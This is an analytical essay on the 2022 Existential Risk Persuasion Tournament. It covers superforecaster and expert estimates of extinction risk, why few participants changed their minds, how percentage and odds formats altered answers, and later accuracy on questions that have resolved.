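The original reading is correct in the special case where panelists expect a unanimous and accurate vote and try to minimize squared error. Bouchard's volcano example is close to this case. If panelists were predicting what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted, the share would be near 0% or 100%, and someone who thought an eruption 51% likely should answer about 51%. Bouchard thought that person should answer 100%, which would be right for minimizing absolute error.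 If two people studying the question closely could read it so differently, many panelists probably did too, and few probably worked out an optimal answer during a long survey.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that a later vote let the institute reward accuracy on a question that facts alone might not settle. He cited reciprocal scoring as a precedent and at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, while agreeing that the report should have said "best matching". Karger argued separately that a forecast of the panel's vote is useful even from someone whose own opinion would never change. These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify reporting the answer as a probability.

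By 2 December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The description was now accurate, but it was still unclear which question each person had answered. The correction also didn't address Bouchard's other objection, that the slow scenario already assumed a good deal of progress and might have pushed answers upward. Murphy replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that "best matching" covered even slower outcomes. Testing whether the scenarios had influenced the answers would require a second version of the question with a lower starting point.

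The panel could have avoided the main problem by asking each person for their own probability as well as a forecast of the vote, as titotal recommended and as the shadowing in the 2022 plan would require. Only the forecast of the vote would earn a reward, but the organisers would not have to infer people's beliefs from what they expected others to say.

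## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

A few months after Karger and colleagues published their plan for extinction-risk tournaments, the Forecasting Research Institute began one. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts made forecasts about the same dangers, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. They could earn money by arguing well. On the questions that had divided them most, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start. The organisers had expected them to end up with similar probabilities, according to Avital Morris, who wrote about the project's next steps with the institute.

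### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another write-up, by Rose Hadshar, reverses the two numbers but reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right.

In episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger explained how the institute chose the experts. Each expert had either published on one of the risks or worked on it in industry. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 30 AI experts answered the main AI questions, while Karger remembers there being only about ten nuclear experts.

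The organisers advertised on a forum for effective altruists with a notice titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which invited people to register by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Of those who took part, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. The panel therefore probably included more people already worried about existential risk than a random sample of specialists would have. The institute acknowledges in its report that the people who signed up may not represent their fields.

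### Four stages and the prizes

In the first stage, everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together. The organisers then combined the teams so that the two groups could argue directly. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at every stage after the first.

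Each team also wrote a document giving the strongest case for its median forecast, the reasons for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. Across the tournament, participants wrote more than five million words.

Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. Karger says the organisers spent about six months on the definitions, and that the definition of an AI catastrophe took up about three pages. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The main tournament left out engineered pathogens because the funders feared debating them would spread dangerous information. The organisers asked about them once, in a survey afterwards.

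The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that applicants would compete on accuracy and on how persuasive their reasons were. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which measured accuracy by how well participants predicted the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. Participants who did this well and also wrote persuasive rationales could earn a bonus.

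The recruitment notice said that good explanations should move other people's views in the right direction. If a question resolves within two years, the organisers can check whether an argument brought its readers closer to the truth. They can't do this for extinction by 2100, so a persuasive case for a wrong number earns the same bonus as one for a right number. The scoring also gave people little reason to let others persuade them, since it didn't penalise them for leaving their long-run estimates unchanged.

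### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the medians for all causes combined, and Hadshar gives the medians for AI. In the table, the rows for AI and nuclear weapons each use only the experts on that row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
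| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.0043% | 0.004% | about 1 |

(At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI extinction, but these are the medians for all causes.)

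The last row covers natural risks, such as asteroids. Karger had thought that experts might give higher numbers for every risk, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. The experts' agreement with the superforecasters on natural risks counts against this. Both groups' figures are also far below the upper bounds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated. The two groups agreed only on risks for which they had a long record to consult.

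Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors on remote islands, whereas an AI might deliberately kill those survivors too. In the later survey, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, lower than the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons.

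Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. They may have allowed for dangers that weren't listed, though medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes.

For AI, Hadshar also gives the medians for the earlier dates.

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
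| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and to eight for 2100. The groups therefore disagreed about the timing of the risk as well as its size. If we take the differences between each group's medians at face value, the superforecasters placed about 92% of this century's risk after 2050, and the AI experts placed 63% there.

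The organisers separated AI experts from experts in other fields and from people who study existential risk in general. One of these other groups was probably more pessimistic about AI than the AI experts were. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the tournament's range for AI extinction as 0.3% to 5%, and the top of that range is above the AI experts' 3%.

The two groups disagreed much less about where to spend money. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The organisers also asked how people would divide $50 billion if nothing were yet being spent on any of the risks. AI again came first, except in the second survey, when superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of it. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw work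 on AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

### Where the two sides disagreed about AI

Karger warns that research assistants had to pick out the patterns in his summary of the AI debates from an enormous amount of text. Less worried participants expected progress to slow down, were more hopeful that developers could align AI with human values, and trusted people not to deploy dangerous systems. More worried participants expected fast progress and thought people would keep giving AI more control because it was so useful.

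The teams also argued about whether an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to devote the many resources needed to reach them. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

This argument matters more for extinction than for catastrophe, but judging by the medians, it seems to explain little of the gap. Dividing each group's median for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. These ratios are only rough guides to how likely each group thought a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone, but they are fairly close, so most of the eightfold gap in the extinction forecasts was already present in the catastrophe forecasts.

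The two groups gave fairly close dates for AI milestones. The median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 for AI experts and 2060 for superforecasters. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. The groups disagreed much more about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which AI experts put at 25% and superforecasters at 2% to 3%. This gap is about as large in relative terms as the one on extinction, although the question wasn't about danger.

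Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. According to Astral Codex Ten, which quotes him at length, many superforecasters in his part of the tournament thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before. But according to the tournament's report, the superforecasters' doubts didn't come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow. Both accounts could be right, because someone can expect AI to pass every test and still doubt that it will change the economy much.

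A survey after the tournament seemed to offer a more direct test. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. If the groups disagreed only about whether AGI would arrive, their estimates should have been similar.

| Extinction estimate in the later survey | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
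| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row uses only the tournament forecasts of people who also took the survey, which is why its figures are lower than the ones above.)

Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate. However, the survey question, as she quotes it, doesn't require AI to be the cause of extinction. The answers for 2100, 1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts, match the medians for extinction from any cause in the main tournament, where nobody had to assume AGI. Some or all of the increase could therefore come from the wording. Even if the increase is real, the experts' answer for 2100 is still six times the superforecasters', so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 would explain only part of the gap.

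### People who predicted others well gave lower estimates

In Hadshar's comparison, the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source than their group as a whole.

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
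| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who understand what others think also understand the world better, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Some evidence supports such a link on short-run questions, the only ones that had resolved when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The pattern could also appear without any link to accuracy, because people often assume that others think as they do. Suppose that the median estimate is 1%, and that everyone predicts a figure halfway between 1% and their own estimate. A forecaster who believes the risk is zero predicts 0.5% and misses by 0.5 percentage points, while one who believes it is 20% predicts 10.5% and misses by 9.5 points. If the organisers measure errors in percentage points, the more worried forecaster gets a much worse score, even if 20%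 is the better estimate of the risk.

Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know one another's habits.

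The samples of AI experts are also very small. The top fifth contained five people, so its median is the third-highest answer. If five people are a random sample from a larger group, there is a 6% chance that the larger group's median lies outside the full range of their answers. The institute's results need this kind of check. The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the tournament report, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). It later used a language model to compare the report with its journal version. According to the model's output, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the team hadn't acted on several major suggestions, including one for more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal said that the model or the evaluators might be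 wrong and invited the team to respond.

### Why so few minds changed

Even the most active participants mostly kept their original views. The institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their forecasts. The tournament can't show whether participants converged on the short-run questions, because too few answered those questions both early and late. Karger calls this a flaw in the project.

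Several participants blamed the format. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single question about pandemics. Replies to his notes often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. His team had a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and he would have preferred three to five. Another wanted calls, because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a comment thread.

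McCluskey thought that the organisers had spread the persuasion over too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few main disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. He made some progress with one superforecaster, who thought that AI could not understand causality. After McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, the superforecaster began to think the problem might be solvable, though he probably had other doubts that they never discussed.

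These accounts suggest why a good argument might not have reached the people who needed to hear it. But weak engagement is probably not the whole explanation, since the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either. Karger later ran a smaller project in which people discussed AI risk for much longer, and he concluded that poor engagement was not the main cause.

About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to one commenter on the announcement. This could have left fewer people to argue the experts' side in the mixed teams. It also makes changes in the medians harder to interpret. For example, if the less worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would rise without anyone becoming more worried.

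Another participant suspected that the teams encouraged loyalty to one's own side. Experts and superforecasters had spent a whole stage in separate teams before they met. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the tournament can't show what would have happened if the teams had been mixed from the start. A future tournament could test this by randomly assigning some people to mixed teams.

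Recruitment could explain why the experts' initial estimates were so much higher. The commenter who raised the dropout rates suggested that taking part was a stranger choice for experts than for superforecasters, who were used to spending long hours on forecasting. The experts who joined might therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The commenter proposed giving all participants a personality test and recruiting academics in unrelated fields as a comparison group.

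The experts' links with effective altruism could explain their AI forecasts better than their nuclear forecasts. Toby Ord, a philosopher closely associated with the movement, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by about 2120 at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. The tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure, even though his definition is broader and his deadline later. If the experts had simply shared the movement's usual views, their nuclear estimate should have been lower.

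Selection may also have affected the superforecasters' numbers. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, hosted a question about catastrophe from any cause that was very similar to the tournament's. In the summer of 2022, its forecasters put the probability at 30%, while the superforecasters gave 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus attracts people who worry about existential risk. Forecasters don't all agree on a low number, so the result depends on which ones an organiser invites.

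Recruitment might help explain, but only indirectly, why people didn't change their estimates once they were arguing. Many of the experts had thought about these risks for years and had probably heard most of the sceptics' arguments. Arguments they had already taken into account would give them no reason to change their estimates.

People who agree about the evidence can also keep disagreeing if they start from different assumptions. Suppose that a superforecaster at 0.38% and an AI expert at 3% both hear an argument that doubles the odds of extinction. By Bayes' rule, the superforecaster's estimate rises to about 0.76% and the expert's to about 5.8%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their odds still differ by a factor of eight, and the gap in percentage points has nearly doubled. For their estimates to converge, one of them would have to know something the other didn't, or treat the other's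 estimate as evidence. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, treated the tournament's estimates as evidence and lowered his own estimate of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

Answers on other subjects support this explanation, since people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests a general view of how fragile the world is. Williams reports that the median year for human extinction was 6261 among the experts and 15,000 among the superforecasters. The experts put a 5% chance on extinction by 2080 and the superforecasters by 2250, which is broadly consistent with their forecasts for 2100.

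But the experts weren't more pessimistic about everything. They expected 55% of people to live under autocracy in 2100, while the superforecasters expected 65.5%, and both groups put the chance of a collapse in world crop production by then at around 6%. Experts gave a 12.5% chance to a self-sustaining space colony by 2100, and superforecasters gave 3%. Together with the forecasts of economic growth, this suggests that the experts expected more radical change of several kinds, both good and bad. A superforecaster who starts from how rarely such changes have happened would doubt all of them.

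Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation for the lack of movement. They say it would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

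This could be because distant deadlines made people careless, or because they sincerely think that AI will look fairly ordinary until 2030 and become dangerous later. They may have overestimated other people's worry through wishful reasoning, or just because most of their friends and colleagues were worried, which is plausible in a group where so many had been to effective altruism meetups. The same tendency to seek confirmation might explain why superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either, but the evidence that Karger and colleagues emphasise concerns the people most worried about AI.

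Different starting assumptions seem the better-supported explanation, because they also account for the disagreements about economic growth and space colonies. Confirmation-seeking may well have added to the disagreements, and the two explanations are hard to separate using forecasts that nobody can score. Morris describes a design that would at least make selective listening harder. Each side would have to show that it understood the other's argument before replying, and both would agree in advance on which short-run results would change their minds.

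## Asking for percentages or for odds

At the end of the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far bigger gap within a single group of people, between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds.

### One sample, two answers

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, close to the experts' 6% and 3%. In a follow-up survey, it showed the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X chance".

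This time the median for extinction was 1 in 15 million, lower than the first answer by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000. Estimates of catastrophe were also much lower. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

The lower figure isn't obviously better. It is about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' median for natural causes alone, and if the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. The estimates for AI relative to all causes changed less between formats, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes when respondents used percentages and 50% when they used odds.

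The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the answers. Everyone also gave percentages first and odds later, so some people may have reconsidered in between or used the second survey to correct an answer they regretted. Even if the examples alone lowered the answers, they might have helped respondents understand how small a one-in-a-million chance is, which would make the second answer more accurate, or they might only have suggested what sort of number to write.

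Readers of the results disagreed about which cause was more likely. One expected the drop to appear even with hardly any examples, because people mostly see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so 0.1% sounds low to them and one in a thousand sounds high, though the two are equal. Another thought the list of rare events mattered more and offered a small bet on it.

### Rounding, anchoring and attention

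Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.001% but has to answer in whole percentages must write either 0% or 1%, and 1% is a thousand times too high. Suppose five people believe the chance is 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.1%, 0.6% and 3%, a median of 0.1%. Their median answer will be 0% if they all round to the nearest whole number, or 1% if they do the same but refuse to write zero.

Rounding can't explain the public's 5%, though. A respondent who thought the chance was one in millions but disliked writing zero would have written 1%, and at least half of the sample wrote 5% or more. The percentage question also accepted very small numbers. According to titotal, who later analysed the individual answers, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%. For nuclear weapons, the median was 1% both by 2030 and by 2050, which looks like a stock answer for something unlikely but possible.

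Anchoring is a more plausible explanation. People who have just seen a number tend to start from it and adjust too little. A request for a percentage makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while a list of odds that runs to 1 in 10 million makes them think of very large denominators. The first survey could therefore have raised people's estimates, the second could have lowered them, or both.

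People tend to overweight a tiny chance once a question draws their attention to it, and this may also have inflated the 5%. But the follow-up survey drew just as much attention to extinction, so if attention were the only cause, the second answer would have been high too.

Pollsters can offer verbal options instead of numbers, but the difficulty remains. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 34% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that humanity would go extinct within 100 years. The same year, the research group Rethink Priorities asked the public about extinction from AI within ten years, and 66% chose the lowest option, "not at all likely". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in a billion could both choose that option.

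### Experiments with response scales

Health researchers have built scales with more room for small chances, because patients often have to judge risks well below 1%. One of these, the magnifier scale, is a line from 0% to 100% with a magnifying glass over the part from 0% to 1%. Inside the glass the scale is logarithmic, so 0.01% is as far from 0.1% as 0.1% is from 1%.

The researchers who developed the magnifier scale asked 207 people to judge six events on it, on two ordinary lines and on a "1 in x" scale. For the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets, the median was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier. The ordinary line's answer is absurdly high, and changing the scale lowered it a thousandfold. Answers about more likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, didn't change.

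The "1 in x" scale came last on every criterion. People's answers on it agreed least with their own ranking of the events and changed most when they repeated the task two weeks later. People also made more mistakes and left more blanks. The institute used the "1 in x" format in its follow-up survey. Since a larger x means a smaller risk, a hurried respondent could easily change the number in the wrong direction, so some of the 750,000-fold drop may be due to confusion.

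A magnifying glass over the low end of a scale may also suggest to respondents that the right answer is low. In *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (2005), Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues had 463 undergraduates use either the magnifier or a standard scale, and first gave half of them numerical information about the risks. Students without that information gave lower answers on the magnifier for common events as well as rare ones, while the choice of scale made no difference among students who had it. In a later study, 222 patients with high blood pressure also gave lower chances of a heart attack or stroke on the magnifier, although neither event was rare for them.

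A later design removes the hint by having everyone first answer on an ordinary line, then showing an enlarged version of the range from 0% to 1% only to people who answered within it. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) cites earlier work in which this procedure reduced answers of 0% and made people's estimates better predictors of their attitudes and behaviour.

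Researchers randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to one of three formats for answering 18 questions about health risks such as flu and heart disease. One group typed a percentage, another clicked on a line, and a third clicked on a line that then magnified the half percentage point on either side of the click. In the group that typed, 31% of answers were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, compared with 5% in each of the other two groups. Many people seem to use 50% to mean that nobody can know. Part of the difference between the groups arose because the computer recorded clicks to two decimal places, while hardly anyone who typed used a decimal. After the researchers rounded all answers to whole percentages, the shares were 32% for typing, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the magnified line.

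The extra precision seemed to be meaningful, since answers on the lines matched respondents' health and behaviour at least as well as typed answers did. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the plain line, which respondents also liked best. Average answers didn't differ systematically between formats, which is somewhat reassuring for ordinary health risks. But an average of ordinary-sized risks would hardly move if some answers changed from 0.1% to 0.001%. Neither kind of enlargement would have revealed much in the public survey on extinction, because someone who first clicked on 5% would never have seen the part of the scale below 1%.

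Asking for a frequency instead of a percentage may lower answers slightly, even without the large denominators used in the institute's follow-up. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* compared a percentage chance of an avalanche with the number of slopes or days out of 100 on which one would occur. The frequency format produced lower averages in some cases, and counting slopes rather than days made no significant difference. The denominator was fixed at 100, so people couldn't go far below 1%, and the study doesn't test what happens when they can write any number.

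The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories had made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the information lost came from the most accurate forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

### Did earlier estimates anchor the experts?

The tournament's participants were not typical members of the public, but they were also shown numbers. The institute's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys. Four gave 5%, and the others gave 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median of 3% was close to most of these figures, and titotal doubts that this is a coincidence. In titotal's account, the experts were reluctant to move far from the listed figures. The superforecasters resisted them better, and noticed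 that most came from people close to effective altruism, who might share a bias.

The individual answers give this only limited support. In titotal's own later analysis, the answers of 27 of the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty. If the list had strongly influenced them, more of their answers should have been close to 5%. The superforecasters read the same material, and their median was 0.38%. Their highest answer was 100 billion times their lowest nonzero answer.

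The experts also gave very small percentages for natural causes of extinction, so the percentage format didn't force them to answer as high as 3% for AI. The listed estimates may still have influenced them.

Any such influence might have lowered some answers. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others saw Toby Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the pessimists' position and didn't want to look more extreme. Without the list, the experts' median could equally have been higher or lower.

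A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised the team, which hadn't spent much time on this kind of framing. The staff member still expected a weaker effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views that the format was less likely to change, and because superforecasters are more fluent in probability than educated members of the public.

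The students in Gurmankin and colleagues' study fit the point about settled views, since the scale stopped affecting their answers once they had a number to rely on. But those students had received facts about known risks. For extinction from AI, the only numbers available are other people's estimates, so an expert whose estimate stays the same when the format changes may still have taken it from an earlier survey.

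The evidence for the argument from fluency is weaker. In the Dutch experiment, people who were good with numbers typed fewer answers of 0%, 50% or 100% than others did, but they gave even fewer when using the lines. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out that the superforecasting programme was never meant to assess extreme events. A superforecaster's record therefore shows skill at telling 60% from 70%, but not necessarily at telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

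A commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. Suppose that switching to odds lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, both much smaller drops than the public's. The median estimates for extinction from any cause would become 0.001% for superforecasters and 0.0006% for experts, making the experts the less worried group. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but the format could affect the gap between the groups as well as the level of their estimates.

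### An experiment that could settle it

The simplest test would randomly assign experts, superforecasters and members of the public to percentages or odds, and separately vary the examples. One commenter proposed pairing percentages with rare events, such as lightning (0.0003%), and odds with common ones, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The scale is responsible if the odds format lowers answers even beside common examples, and the examples are responsible if answers fall only beside rare events. To test titotal's objection, the organisers would also have to give some participants the list of earlier estimates and others no list, or one with mostly low figures.

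The number of experts needed depends on the size of the effect. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of two powers of ten, two groups of 15 would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a hundredfold shift by the usual 5% standard. Detecting a threefold shift with the same reliability would take about 250 people in each group. The roughly 30 AI experts in the tournament would have been enough to find out whether their answers were anything like as unstable as the public's. The Forecasting Research Institute now has a standing panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a wave that asked all three groups about catastrophes killing more than 10% of the world's population.

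Random assignment would show how much the format matters, but not which format gives better answers. To help address this, the institute's plan in Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, would have top forecasters judge very small probabilities in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true chances. The organisers would also check whether the forecasters' answers contradicted one another. The plan also suggests trying comparisons, in which a forecaster would say whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, that of a lightning strike. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a narrower figure.

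Pinsent also expected most errors to be overestimates, because people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001% and so are more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way round. The plan mentions an argument that if forecasters can't tell these probabilities apart, governments should treat a 0.000001% risk of catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. This argument treats the two mistakes alike. If Pinsent is right, following it would make governments more cautious than the forecasters' confusion alone would justify, because many of the answers would already be too high.

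## Experts and superforecasters on questions that have resolved

The 2022 tournament included many questions about subjects other than extinction. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about 2100 than the others.

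### How close the two groups were

The institute compares groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread, because errors in dollars, percentages and years can't be averaged directly. The most accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, which is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The experts in the comparison were forecasting in their own fields, where they should have had their greatest advantage.

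The educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the questions could separate careful forecasters from casual ones, but there was no clear difference between experts and superforecasters. A modest difference might still exist, because there were only 38 questions and several depended on the same developments.

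Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This result provides little information about extinction, because the no-change rule predicts human survival every year and will be right until humans go extinct.

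Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on green technology

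Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test based on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
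| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models probably drove all four outcomes, so the evidence is closer to one observation than to four. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. If the outcomes were completely tied together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the factor would be less than four. The experts still seem to have understood AI progress better.

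Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, but it scored 50%. That result came out early in the tournament, so participants had a chance to allow for it.

On climate technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction.

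| Quantity in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters' median for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. AI experts may have known something that superforecasters didn't, or experts may tend to expect more from the technologies they study. Two fields are too few to tell these explanations apart.

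The institute's standing panel on AI has since underestimated progress too. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the best score in 2026 will be at least 33%.

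A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so an error of three problems made the experts look four years too slow. They still underestimated progress, as usual, but much of the apparent size of their error comes from the test having so few problems.

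### Why the scores don't settle the dispute about extinction

The institute hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. It divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were good at predicting one another's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of AI risk, but those who were good at predicting events did not.

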